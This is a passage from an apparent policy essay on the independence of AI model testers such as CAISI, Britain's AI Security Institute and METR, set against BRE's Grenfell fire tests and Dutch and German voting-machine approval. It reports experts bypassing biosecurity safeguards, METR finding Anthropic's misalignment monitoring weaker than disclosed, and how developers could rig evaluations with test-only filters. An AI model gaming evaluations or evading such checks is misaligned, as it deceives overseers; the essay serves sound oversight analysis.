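The criticism concerns what CAISI chose to test and how the government used the results. The administration's AI Action Plan had instructed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the findings by saying "American AI dominates". One test counted how often models repeated misleading claims of the Chinese Communist Party, but CAISI ran no equivalent test for claims that suit the US government. CAISI also tested no models from third countries, so the evaluation cannot show how far the weaknesses were specific to DeepSeek. It reported that an American model cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance, which is useful to buyers but has little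 to do with security.

In a March presentation, NIST (2026) said CAISI's focus areas included spreading AI through the American economy, shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI", and tracking competition with China. An evaluator with those aims has an interest in finding that Chinese models are worse than American ones. It could still measure them correctly, but readers should look closely at which tests it ran and which it left out.

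Selective publication raises a similar problem. NIST's centre and Britain's institute released joint reports on two American models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, in late 2024. CAISI has since tested many more American models under agreements with their developers, but the public has seen little of the results. A detailed report on a Chinese competitor's faults is less informative when comparable reports on American models stay private.

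### CAISI moves towards the White House

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that during 2026 CAISI stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems perform, and that Congress began asking why in August. CAISI has continued to publish guidance, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra help that a model gives its users. Other testers can use such methods, but the guidance does not show how a particular model performed. NIST's face recognition programme, by contrast, publishes results under each developer's name.

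The centre hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. By October the administration had changed the centre's name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a 12 October report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally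 to a White House office.

Critics fear that political staff could soften a finding to please the industry, while others argue that being close to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. A tester with the president's attention is more likely to get a dangerous model delayed, but a president who has promised that the country will lead the world in AI may not welcome a public report that the country's best model is unsafe. Being part of a measurement institute gave CAISI some distance from such decisions, but it loses some of that distance if its senior staff work for the people who make them.

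The centre's relationship with industry is also awkward. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. Companies are more willing to share unreleased models with a helpful partner than with an inspector, but a partner may hesitate to criticise them publicly.

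### Nuclear knowledge that the tester cannot share

Some tests need people with secret knowledge. An AI company cannot easily judge whether its model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, because most of its staff do not know which details matter, and often are not legally allowed to know. The people who do know work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American arsenal, and for the national laboratories that design and maintain the weapons.

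The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models for this risk in April 2024. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025), the NNSA gave the company a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about, say, nuclear power or medicine. Anthropic turned the list into an automatic filter. In tests on artificial conversations, the filter caught about 95 per cent of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones.

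Neither side could have done this alone, because the government had the knowledge and Anthropic had the model and the means to build the filter into its service. But outsiders have to take much of it on trust because they can't see the government's test results. Artificial conversations may also be easier to classify than conversations with someone trying to hide their purpose. And since the agency helped design the filter, it would not be a fully independent judge of whether the filter works.

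Secrecy is justified here because a detailed report on what the model got right could help somebody build a weapon. A laboratory could still publish how many tests it ran, whether it had enough access, and whether the developer fixed the problems it found.

### Federally funded research centres

Nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories are federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs). An FFRDC works for the government over the long term, but a university, company or non-profit runs it. The Defense Department sponsors other FFRDCs, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

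The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government contracts, has long allowed a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) to see government and supplier data that an ordinary contractor would not, including sensitive and proprietary information. In return, the centre must act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, avoid organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It may not use its privileged position to compete with private companies, and it generally cannot bid against them for federal work. The sponsoring agreement lasts at most five years, after which the sponsor must review whether it still needs the centre.

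These rules address a difficulty that Fraunhofer and LNE face, because a company has less reason to fear sharing its secrets with a laboratory that cannot use them to compete with it. Unlike short grants, long agreements also let a centre keep specialists between projects.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department appoint FFRDCs to check the evaluations under the June order. The NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. An FFRDC would examine the evidence, and the agencies would still make the final decision. The government already uses a similar division of work when it approves cloud computing services. The Federation expects the extra cost to be manageable because these centres already have secure buildings, technical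 staff and defence contracts.

It also argues that FFRDCs have no stake in the outcome, because their agreements restrict outside work and they do not depend on developers for funding. This is mostly convincing with regard to developers, but the regulation leaves it to each agreement whether a centre may work for anyone besides its sponsor, and the national laboratories do take some industry money. The laboratories also use developers' products. In January 2025, for instance, OpenAI agreed to put its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos.

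The proposal does less to protect a centre from the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a Pentagon-sponsored FFRDC would be checking its sponsor's work. The centre might hesitate to report that the NSA had set the threshold badly, especially in the year before its agreement was due for renewal. An Energy Department laboratory would be somewhat more independent. In either case, the right to see suppliers' data would not oblige an AI developer to hand over an unreleased model.

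### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain created a new body to test models before release instead of giving the work to an existing laboratory. The AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce and is now a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The same ministry owns the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), but NPL has more organisational independence because it is a separate corporation with its own management, while the institute's staff are civil servants inside the ministry.

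The British institute's reported funding is £66 million a year, about eight times the $10 million budget that the Associated Press gives for CAISI, its American counterpart. If one researcher costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The British institute has had more than 100 technical staff.

The institute also has priority use of the national programme of research computers, on which the government planned to spend about £1.5 billion. These include Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has more than 5,000 processors. The institute shares the computers with universities, so the £1.5 billion is not a measure of its own resources. It can run open-weight models on these public machines without asking a developer for credits. Closed models normally stay on their developers' computers, however much public computing is available.

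The AI Security Institute says it tries to test models likely to match or exceed the best existing ones, using the amount of computing power that went into training as a rough guide. It acknowledges that this could miss a dangerous model trained with little computing power. It would ideally test again whenever a model improves during training or gains new tools after release. Its testing software, Inspect, is free for anyone to use, which makes it easier for outsiders to repeat its methods.

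The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 summarised two years of testing. On hacking tasks at the level of an apprentice, models succeeded about half the time on average, compared with about a tenth of the time in early 2024. The institute also measured how long experts needed to find a general method of getting past the safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. The experts succeeded with both, taking about ten minutes on the first and more than seven hours on the second. The report mostly describes trends without attaching scores to named models, so it is more useful to governments than to someone choosing a product.

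The institute's later test on a simulated company network was more specific. An OpenAI model completed the attack in two of ten attempts. This shows that the model can complete the attack, which is the most important point for security, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed. If the attempts were independent, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent. A real company might also have staff who notice the attack and respond, which a simulation may not reproduce.

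Publishing such a result about a leading American company is a good sign, but Britain's government has its own interest in the companies that the institute tests. On 14 February 2025, the ministry announced the institute's new name and an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI in public services. It also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A ministry that controls an evaluator's remit can decide which questions the evaluator asks, without having to alter any findings.

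### Pay and recruitment

People who can test the most advanced models can usually also get jobs building them. In 2025 the institute advertised technical jobs paying about £65,000 to £145,000. At the bottom of that range, about £36,000 was the normal civil service salary and the rest was a special technical allowance. At the top, the allowance made up more than half of the pay. British universities typically paid postdoctoral researchers about £37,000 to £47,000.

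The allowance lets the institute compete for people an ordinary public laboratory would struggle to hire. An institute like NPL probably could not offer the same allowance to one AI team without causing resentment among its other scientists, who may be just as qualified but work in fields where companies pay less.

Pay explains less of the difference between Britain and the United States. The ordinary American federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, close to the British institute's top rate at the exchange rates of the time. CAISI's small budget and rapid changes of director are probably bigger obstacles to hiring. A researcher who could earn over $300,000 at an AI company might accept less for interesting public work, but would be less likely to accept it at a centre that has stopped publishing and may soon change directors again.

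Even Britain's higher pay is well below what the companies offer, so the institute relies on people who want to do this work. Some came from those companies, including Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming the institute's chief scientist. Such people know the industry, but they may have friends at the companies, hold shares in them or hope to return. An institute can require staff to sell their shares and stay out of tests of a former employer's models, but if it excludes everyone with recent industry experience, it will lose many of the best testers.

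### What METR could see

METR, a non-profit evaluator, lacks the state's secret knowledge and money, but it has sometimes seen material that is not public. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue aims their developer did not intend, was low. METR thought the claim was probably right, mostly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

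METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's risk report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than a reader of the public evidence would think.

An outside expert who read only the public report, however carefully, would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring. Readers of METR's review cannot check the withheld examples, but they learn which way the examples changed a specialist's opinion. METR saw the examples because Anthropic allowed it, and Anthropic could refuse next time. An FFRDC's contract with its sponsor gives it steadier access to government secrets, but the sponsor may be the only reader of its findings.

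## Fire tests at Britain's Building Research Establishment

The Building Research Establishment (BRE) tests building materials and advised the British government on fire safety for decades. It was a government laboratory until the government privatised it in 1997, whereas the state still owns NPL. BRE's record under public and private ownership helps show how much ownership affects a tester's judgement.

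On 14 June 2017 a fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower with panels made of two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), these panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast, and the plastic foam insulation behind them contributed. Most of the foam was Celotex's RS5000, and a small amount was Kingspan's K15. Both companies had used BRE tests to sell their foam for tall buildings.

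### A test that only BRE could run

Official guidance said that insulation on buildings over 18 metres tall should be of "limited combustibility", which plastic foam is not. From 2006 the guidance also allowed a wall to contain combustible materials if a full-size sample of the wall passed a fire test called BS 8414. Makers of plastic foam therefore wanted a wall containing their product to pass the test.

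The Grenfell Tower Inquiry describes the method. The client decides what the wall consists of, and builders put up two sections at a right angle, each at least eight metres high. At the foot of the main section is an opening two metres square, where a burning stack of softwood imitates a room fire that has broken out through a window. Heat sensors sit 2.5 and 5 metres above the opening. Timing starts once a lower sensor has stayed at 200°C or more for 30 seconds. The wall fails if an upper sensor shows a rise of more than 600°C for at least 30 seconds within the next 15 minutes. Staff put out the wood after half an hour and watch the wall for up to another half hour. They stop the test early if flames rise above the rig, and since 2013 stopping during the first half hour has ruled out a pass.

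A pass applies only to the whole wall tested on the rig, not to the insulation by itself or to the same insulation behind different cladding.

For years BRE was the only British laboratory able to run the test, probably because BRE had invented it. Raymond Connolly, a BRE scientist, designed the original rig for a government study published in 1994, and his colleagues developed his work into a method that became a British Standard in 2002. BRE staff also wrote the pass criteria, and one of them, Sarah Colwell, later chaired the standards committee for the test. A competitor would have needed accreditation and a very large hall to run a test that had no European equivalent.

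A client who disliked BRE's verdict had no other British laboratory to go to, which should have made it easier for BRE to be strict. But BRE could still lose business if clients gave up testing, and satisfied clients might return with more walls to test.

### The two Celotex tests

Celotex was losing business to Kingspan. It estimated that between August 2012 and January 2013 it had missed the chance to sell 70,000 square metres of insulation because it had no product for tall buildings. Jonathan Roper, a recent business graduate with no scientific training, ran the project to develop one. In November 2013 he gave his manager several options. One was to take the view that the foam should not go behind most cladding panels because it would burn. He estimated that a wall with aluminium composite panels and improved fire barriers had less than a 50 per cent chance of passing, and that a wall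 with more fire-resistant panels had an 80 per cent chance. Celotex chose the second wall.

BRE ran the first test on 14 February 2014 under its burn hall manager, Philip Clark. It ended after 26 minutes, when flames rose over the top of the rig. Clark's head camera recorded him saying that he had "seen worse" and that it was not bad for a first attempt. He then switched the camera off. Roper testified that Clark also suggested strengthening the outer panels to stop them cracking, and thought 12 mm panels might be thick enough. Clark denied commenting on the wall or advising on changes. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry believed Roper, partly because the recording contradicted Clark.

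Celotex then changed the wall.

| | 14 February 2014 | 2 May 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Cladding panels | 8 mm | 12 mm, but 8 mm over the added boards |
| Boards between cladding and insulation | None | 6 mm magnesium oxide, at the upper sensors and the top of the rig |
| Gaps between panels | Wider | Under 10 mm |
| Result | Fail | Pass |

Magnesium oxide does not burn, and Celotex put it where the upper sensors would measure the heat. Nobody knows whether the wall would have passed without it, because Celotex changed several things at once. One Celotex employee recalled Clark saying that the wall would have passed anyway.

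Clark told the inquiry that he had not known about the boards and would have stopped the test if he had. According to the trade magazine Building, he said the hall was very busy and BRE relied heavily on its clients' honesty. But the evidence against him is strong. He had signed for the thinner panels, whose different colour made a red band across the rig. The man who built the rig said nobody had hidden anything from BRE, and the rig stood for 17 days after the test. During the test, Clark's camera recorded him saying that a flame had died down "now that the board is there". Roper later asked him to make sure someone photographed the exact spot where the boards were. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that Clark knew about them, though it found no evidence that he stood to gain personally.

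### How the boards disappeared from the report

Clark's draft report left the boards out of its description of the wall but included a photograph that showed them. Celotex asked him to remove the photograph and gave a false reason. BRE kept the photograph, but two colleagues reviewed the report without asking about the white layer in it. BRE issued the report on 1 August 2014. A separate classification report, which recorded the pass, had the same incomplete description and no photographs. Celotex gave a still shorter version to customers, including Harley, the contractor that installed Grenfell's cladding.

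NHBC, a private company that checks building work, was harder to convince. In June 2014 it raised a concern that Celotex had over-engineered the rig with large, thick panels and hardly any gaps, and by January 2015 it was refusing to accept the test as evidence for general use. Although Celotex had not told NHBC about the boards or the failed first test, NHBC could tell the result was weak evidence just by asking whether the wall resembled those on real buildings.

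An accurate report would have shown buyers that the wall Celotex advertised had not passed in the form described. It still would not have supported the wall at Grenfell, which had aluminium and polyethylene panels instead of Celotex's fibre cement.

### Kingspan's changed foam

A wall containing K15 had met the criteria in a 2005 test, although Building reports that BRE's records contained a serious mistake. Flames had climbed four metres in five minutes, but someone copied the time from the wrong column, so the data showed ten minutes. In 2006 Kingspan changed the foam's chemistry and perforated its foil covering. It kept citing the 2005 test without telling customers that the product had changed.

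BRE tested a wall with the new foam on 20 December 2007, this time behind solid aluminium panels. The fire broke through the top barrier after 17 minutes, and the test ended early because the laboratory might have caught fire. In an internal report, Ivor Meredith of Kingspan described a "raging inferno" and recorded BRE's comments. BRE's official view was that the whole wall had failed and no single component was responsible. It also said unofficially that the foam had been fully involved, had gone on burning after the original fire was out, and had not behaved like that in 2005.

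BRE's witnesses denied making official and unofficial comments. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry preferred Meredith's account, which he had written at the time and other documents supported. In one email he asked Colwell to confirm that BRE would not state in writing that flames spreading across the foam had caused the failure.

One scientific argument for the official position is that burning a single wall cannot separate the effect of the insulation from that of the panels and barriers. But BRE could have reported what its staff saw the foam do without claiming that the foam caused the failure. Kingspan's managers later used the same argument to explain why they had not considered withdrawing the product. Three more walls with the new foam failed in 2008, and Kingspan kept selling it based on the 2005 test.

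A competitor of Kingspan also warned BRE. Building reports that Roper told Stephen Howard, a BRE manager, four years before the fire that Kingspan was selling K15 for many kinds of wall that its test did not cover. Howard took no action within BRE and said that Roper had not given him further details. In 2014, Howard and another colleague reviewed Clark's report on the Celotex test.

### The aluminium panels of 2001

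The clearest warning about Grenfell's cladding came from fire tests that BRE ran in 2001 and 2002 under a contract with the ministry responsible for building rules. BRE burned 14 full-size walls, one of which had aluminium panels with a polyethylene core. That wall exceeded the outside temperature limit within three minutes. After five minutes the flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the test facility, and staff ended the test before six minutes had passed.

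Colwell was shocked. She and her colleague Debbie Smith told the Grenfell Tower Inquiry that the test had shown them that such panels were unsuitable for tall buildings. BRE's report to the ministry in September 2002 left this out. It called the product an "aluminium sheet" and noted that it had done very badly in some smaller tests despite reaching Class 0, the top British rating for surfaces. The report added that the matter might require further consideration because the guidance asked for Class 0.

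BRE thought its job was to supply the data and the ministry's was to interpret them. Anthony Burd, the official who received the report, thought BRE should explain what the results meant. He knew the fire had been fast and fierce, but believed the existing rules already kept such panels off tall buildings. Neither organisation published the results until after the inquiry had begun. The same project found that only four of 11 products sold as Class 0 met that rating, and nobody told the manufacturers of the other seven.

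BRE had no manufacturer to please in this case. It measured the danger correctly and gave its client the figures, but an official without his own scientific advisers also needed the conclusion.

### What the inquiry blamed

The Construction Index, a trade news site, published a long extract from the inquiry's conclusions about BRE. The inquiry found that BRE knew companies might exploit their relationship with it but did too little to make staff keep their distance from them. In 2004 Colwell went beyond explaining the test to Kingspan and advised it on how best to meet the criteria. During another Kingspan test in March 2014, a camera recorded Clark advising the company on how to argue about the results.

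Clark had received no training in independence or impartiality, and no manager had discussed with him what advice he could give. BRE had no compulsory training. Its burn hall staff had not learned to read architectural drawings, although their job included checking walls against them.

The evidence of a commercial motive is less direct. When an industry group planned to discuss combustible insulation in July 2014, Smith was alarmed at the threat to BRE's position as the leading adviser on the subject. The inquiry saw this as putting BRE's business ahead of public safety, and concluded that BRE had sacrificed rigour and independence for "financial sustainability". That is plausible, but Clark could also have been trying to help people he met regularly, without anyone setting limits on the help he gave.

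In a statement to the Construction Index, BRE welcomed the inquiry's report and expressed sympathy for the bereaved. It promised to review the recommendations and work with the government on a new testing regime, but did not address the individual findings.

### Why accreditation did not catch it

BRE was accredited to run BS 8414, but it maintained that the make-up of the wall was entirely a matter for the client. The inquiry said that nothing in ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, prevented BRE from checking that the wall matched its description.

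Accreditation assessors probably missed the problem because BRE's written rules were better than its practice. Its procedures of May 2013, which Clark was responsible for compiling, required staff to check all the components. BRE had forms for these checks, but Clark said staff did not normally use them. The procedures also required the project officer to compare the rig with the drawings and request new drawings if the two differed. For the second Celotex test, BRE had only the drawings of the first rig. An assessor who read the procedures could have found them sound. To discover the fault, the assessor would have had to watch a rig being built, or compare a finished report with its photographs and delivery notes.

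Certificates from other bodies did not make up for this, because they largely repeated the manufacturers' claims. The British Board of Agrément, which certifies building products, stated that K15 was Class 0 without any test of the current foam to support it, and took other important wording directly from Kingspan. Local Authority Building Control copied an email from Roper, including a typing error, into a certificate for RS5000. A buyer could reasonably have thought that several organisations had checked these products.

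### Was privatisation to blame?

BRE made one of its worst mistakes while the government still owned it, although The Construction Index introduces its extract by saying that commercialisation corrupted BRE after 1997. In April 1991 a fire climbed the outside of all 11 storeys of Knowsley Heights, a block near Liverpool, though nobody died. The ministry had funded the block's new cladding, and according to Inside Housing's *How the government missed the chance to prevent the cladding crisis*, BRE had monitored the project. BRE then investigated the fire for the ministry, even though it had helped to oversee the cladding work.

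BRE's report drew attention to missing fire barriers and did not mention that the panels themselves could burn. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry thought the investigators had confused Class 0, which describes a material's surface, with non-combustibility. The ministry's press office had asked officials to play down the fire, but the inquiry did not connect that request with BRE's mistake.

The publicly owned laboratory could also be frank. In his 1994 study Connolly burned ten kinds of wall and reported that small tests like those for Class 0 did not reflect the danger of a complete wall. The ministry had commissioned the study, but it kept Class 0 in its guidance. (The inquiry's later statement that it found no sign of BRE drawing this weakness to the ministry's attention is hard to square with Connolly's report.)

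After privatisation, BRE's work for the ministry had problems that had little to do with manufacturers. In 1999 a cladding fire at Garnock Court, a Scottish tower block, killed one person. BRE told the local council that the panels had very probably never met Class 0 and suggested non-combustible replacements. Its report to the ministry left out both points. The inquiry thought someone had probably removed the references to Class 0 deliberately, but could not establish who or why. Brian Martin, one of the fire's investigators, was by then dividing his time between BRE and the ministry.

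The ministry also narrowed what it asked BRE to do. After a fire at Lakanal House in London killed six people in July 2009, the ministry ended BRE's investigation within 25 days, before BRE had worked out how the fire spread. BRE's investigators were disappointed, but BRE made no formal objection. From 2012 the ministry told BRE not to volunteer policy recommendations from its study of real fires. The budget for that study stayed at about £100,000 a year from 2006 to 2017, which in practice left about 15 minutes to write up each fire. BRE used the same paragraph in all its final research reports from 2001 to 2015 to state that the regulations were effective overall.

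Privatisation better explains what happened in the burn hall, where manufacturers were paying for tests they badly wanted to pass. Even there, its effect is hard to prove, because BS 8414 dates from 2002, so Clark's tests can't be compared with similar ones from BRE's years in public ownership. Privatisation explains much less about the advice to government, because the ministry was an important client before and after 1997, and in both periods it could decide what BRE investigated and ignore what it found.

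In December 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres tall in England, and the Building Safety Act 2022 created a regulator for high-rise buildings. The inquiry recommended a single regulator for the whole construction industry. The government accepted this in February 2025 but declined to let the regulator test and certify products, because that would create a new conflict of interest. A regulator that had certified a dangerous product would have to admit its own mistake to act against it.

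### When a developer configures the AI system

An AI developer usually prepares the system that outsiders test, much as Celotex designed its own wall. The developer could add a filter that blocks dangerous requests during the test and leave it out of the version that customers get. Clark could see a red band across the rig, but a tester with black-box access might see only a refusal, and would not know whether it came from the model or a filter.

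AI developers could repeat Kingspan's reliance on an old test without intending to deceive, because they update their models often and may keep the same name. A company could also quote a result for a chatbot with strict filters when selling the same model as an agent that can run software. A developer whose system fails a test could use the tester's advice to adjust it until it passes, then publish only the last result. Readers who don't know about the earlier failures cannot judge whether the advice made the system safer or only helped it pass that test.

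A tester can guard against some of this by recording the exact model version, instructions, filters and settings, and by listing every attempt. For an open-weight model, it can check that the files it tested are identical to those the developer released. For a closed model, it can repeat part of the test through an ordinary customer account after release and see whether the answers differ. If the tester also had a version without safeguards, as the AI Security Institute requests, it needs to report which version produced each result.

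## Approval of voting machines in the Netherlands and Germany

Unlike BRE's burn hall staff, who did not follow their own written procedures, the Dutch institute TNO seems to have followed the rules when it tested voting machines. But those rules, which TNO had helped to write, hardly dealt with tampering. Germany's national measurement institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), examined machines from the same manufacturer, Nedap, and also found them satisfactory.

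### How TNO came to write the rules

In 1966, 13 Dutch municipalities tried American voting machines, and nearly all the machines recorded an abnormal number of blank votes. TNO then worked on a design that suited the long Dutch lists of candidates, according to *Stemmachines, een verweesd dossier* (Hermans and van Twist, 2007), the report of an official commission. Nedap built the machine and later took over the design.

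TNO was already the only tester of voting machines under Dutch rules from 1989, which contained no technical standards. In 1990 the interior ministry set up a working group to write some. TNO drafted the technical part, because the ministry's officials were mainly experts in constitutional and electoral law. The state secretary signed the new rules on 11 July 1997, and 11 days later the ministry again made TNO the only testing body, although the new rules allowed for several.

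The rules required a tester to be independent of everyone with a direct or indirect interest in voting machines. TNO no longer designed the machines, but it had an interest in the rules because it had helped to write them, and anyone who found a gap would be criticising its work. Hermans and van Twist concluded that an institution that helps to write such rules should generally not test machines against them.

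### What the rules covered

A supplier first needed approval for a prototype, based on TNO's statement that it met the requirements. The supplier then offered at least ten finished machines, and TNO picked one and checked that it sufficiently matched the prototype. TNO had to repeat this check at least once every four years. Among other things, a machine had to:

- work at temperatures from 5 to 40°C and through power cuts of half a second
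- resist dripping water
- survive being dropped in its packaging from a height of 25 centimetres, twice on each side
- store every vote redundantly, with a failure rate of one in a million
- have buttons at least 10 millimetres wide that were easy to press

These requirements are sensible, since a machine that loses votes in a power cut could spoil an election. The rules also required the machine to store each vote as the voter cast it, and to limit accidental or deliberate misuse as far as was reasonably feasible. But they did not require the tester to check whether somebody could open the machine and replace its program. Jacobs and Pieters (2009) note in *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* that most of the reliability and security requirements concerned normal circumstances, not fraud.

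In its 1990 draft, TNO said that nobody should be able to change the software after programming. *Electronic Voting Project Management in the Netherlands*, from NDI, an American institute that promotes democracy, therefore goes slightly too far in stating that TNO's proposals did not address manipulation at all. But neither TNO nor the ministry followed up with a threat analysis of who might attack a machine, how they could get to it and what they could change.

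The rules also did not cover how municipalities stored and transported the machines, or the software that added up the results. Nedap persuaded the working group to exclude the device that loaded the candidates' names into the machine. A meaningful recount was impossible because the machine could only print totals from its own memory, including any errors.

The check on finished machines was also a weak defence against tampering. If somebody had altered one in every 20 machines, a check of one machine chosen at random would have missed the tampering 95 per cent of the time. The choice was not random, because the supplier provided the ten machines.

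### Who paid and who saw the reports

The suppliers paid for TNO's tests, and Germany's voting machine ordinance, published by the Bundeswahlleiterin (the federal returning officer), made the manufacturer pay for PTB's examination. There is no sign that either institute passed a machine that had failed a required test, so payment by the manufacturer explains less here than at BRE.

TNO was in some ways much better placed than today's testers of AI models. It was the only outside body with the machines' source code, although NDI's *Netherlands* (2013) says it is unclear whether TNO ever checked all of it. The minister also relied on TNO's statement when deciding whether to approve a machine, and no municipality could use a machine without that approval.

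But hardly anyone could check TNO's work. The minister officially received only a letter from the supplier with TNO's statement attached, not the test reports, and the ministry did not know TNO's test plan. The public could not see the reports either. The suppliers regarded their source code as a trade secret, and the rules bound the tester's staff to professional secrecy. Trade secrecy is a reason to withhold source code, but hardly a description of what the tester had and had not tried. TNO has also withheld details in other work, publishing car emission results without naming the cars.

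The government gazette printed the requirements in 1997, so anyone could have noticed that they contained little about fraud, and a few people did raise the problem. In 1998 a newspaper asked whether a computer whizz-kid could change a result. The state secretary, Kohnstamm, who had decided against a paper record of each vote in 1997, now argued for one, but his successors did not introduce it. In 2004, after doubts about their security, the Irish government decided not to use the Nedap machines it had bought. The Dutch ministry still did not order its own review.

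### The demonstration of October 2006

In 2006 Rop Gonggrijp and other computer experts started a campaign group called "We do not trust voting computers". They bought and borrowed Nedap machines from municipalities, which no rule prevented, and worked out how the program functioned without seeing its source code.

On 4 October a Dutch group replaced a voting machine's program on national television in less than five minutes. A replacement program could count votes for one party as votes for another, and neither voters nor election officials would be likely to notice. The group also found that it could tell how somebody was voting by picking up the machine's radio signals from several metres away. According to EDRi's *European e-voting machines cracked by Dutch group* (2006), Dutch voters cast 90 per cent of their votes on such machines.

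Nobody has shown that this ever happened in a real election. The Dutch ministry argued that a small number of votes would have little influence on the result in a proportional system, and that existing safeguards were enough to prevent fraud. But those safeguards were sometimes poor. Rotterdam, for example, kept its machines in an unguarded warehouse on an industrial estate.

With an election due on 22 November, the ministry had the machines sealed and their program chips replaced with ones that nobody could reprogram. It also asked the intelligence service, the AIVD, to measure the machines' radio signals. The AIVD found a worse problem in a touch-screen machine from another supplier, Sdu. Someone tens of metres away could pick up the image on its screen. The minister suspended that machine's approval on 30 October, about five weeks after publishing it. TNO's tests had not covered these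 signals, because the technical rules protected the secrecy of stored votes but not of votes being cast.

Sdu then modified its machine. In January 2007 TNO's former testing department, by then a separate company called Brightsight, approved a new version under the 1997 rules. The AIVD tested several versions that month, and all of them gave off too much radiation. The two testers may both have done their tests correctly, because the AIVD checked whether someone could eavesdrop on the machine, while Brightsight checked whether it still sufficiently matched the approved prototype. Brightsight could have done that test honestly and competently and still missed the main danger, because the test didn't cover it.

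### The two commissions

In their April 2007 report, Hermans and van Twist blamed the ministry most, for relying entirely on the suppliers and TNO for decades and never having a threat analysis made. They found that TNO had tested by the rules, but criticised it for not raising new risks such as radiation. They recommended that the minister decide what the machines must do, that several independent scientific institutions turn this into technical requirements, and that the government choose testers by tender and review the requirements every two years.

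The second commission, the Election Process Advisory Commission, looked at how the country should vote in future. Its report, *Voting with confidence* (2007), found that nobody had properly regulated the requirements for election equipment, their enforcement or the equipment's security. The commission preferred paper ballots because they are transparent and easy to verify. It would also have accepted a machine that printed a ballot for the voter to check and put in a box, with a separate machine to count the ballots. People could then recount the ballots by hand even if a tester had missed a software fault.

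The government withdrew the 1997 rules in October 2007 according to Jacobs and Pieters, or in February 2008 according to NDI. A prototype of the ballot printer with enough shielding against eavesdropping weighed almost 100 kilograms, and testing thousands of printers individually would have been too complicated. The Netherlands returned to hand-counted paper ballots in 2008. Jacobs, a professor of computer security, served on the second commission, so his account is partly an insider's.

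### PTB and the German constitutional court

Nedap applied for German approval in 1997, when the country's rules did not yet cover computerised voting machines. According to the *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht), PTB noted this gap in a September 1998 report but gave the machine a positive technical evaluation. The interior ministry then changed the rules, and from 1999 PTB checked machines against official construction guidelines. About two million people in five states voted on Nedap machines in the 2005 federal election.

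The ministry refused to publish PTB's reports or the documents Nedap had given PTB, citing the company's trade secrets. Two voters challenged the use of the machines, and the case reached the constitutional court. PTB told the court that the challengers had ignored the established procedures around an election, and that the security requirements had to be judged in the context of those procedures. This is a reasonable point about outsiders who want to tamper with machines, but it is less convincing about an employee of the manufacturer, who could change the program before any machine reached a town hall.

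PTB's approach changed little after the Dutch demonstration. Kommune21's *Neue Wahlgeräte zugelassen* (2007) reports that the ministry approved a new version of the Nedap machines in November 2007, after PTB found that it met the technical requirements. The new version had many improvements, but by then the Dutch had decided that their own requirements were inadequate.

In March 2009 the court ruled that using the machines in 2005 had been unconstitutional. It reasoned that elections transfer power from the people to parliament, so the people must be able to check them. When a state uses electronic machines, citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without expert knowledge. The Nedap machines stored votes only electronically. Voters could see that the machine had registered a vote, but not whether it had recorded the right one. Officials could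 compare the number of votes with the number of voters but could not check the count itself.

The court also ruled that an official examination of sample machines cannot make up for this. Even publishing the examination reports and the source code would not help much, because only specialists could judge them. The machines would therefore have been unconstitutional even if PTB had examined them perfectly. The court left open whether the machines had met the guidelines and whether PTB's examination had been adequate. It let the election result stand because there was no sign that any machine had malfunctioned or been manipulated.

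### Is it enough to test what the law prescribes?

TNO and PTB can both say in their defence that they tested what the law prescribed. This defence has considerable merit, because a manufacturer needs to know the requirements in advance, and a laboratory that adds its own could treat companies unequally. When the minister introduced a limit on radio signals that was not in the rules, Sdu felt unfairly treated, partly because the technical details were secret, and went to court to get more tests.

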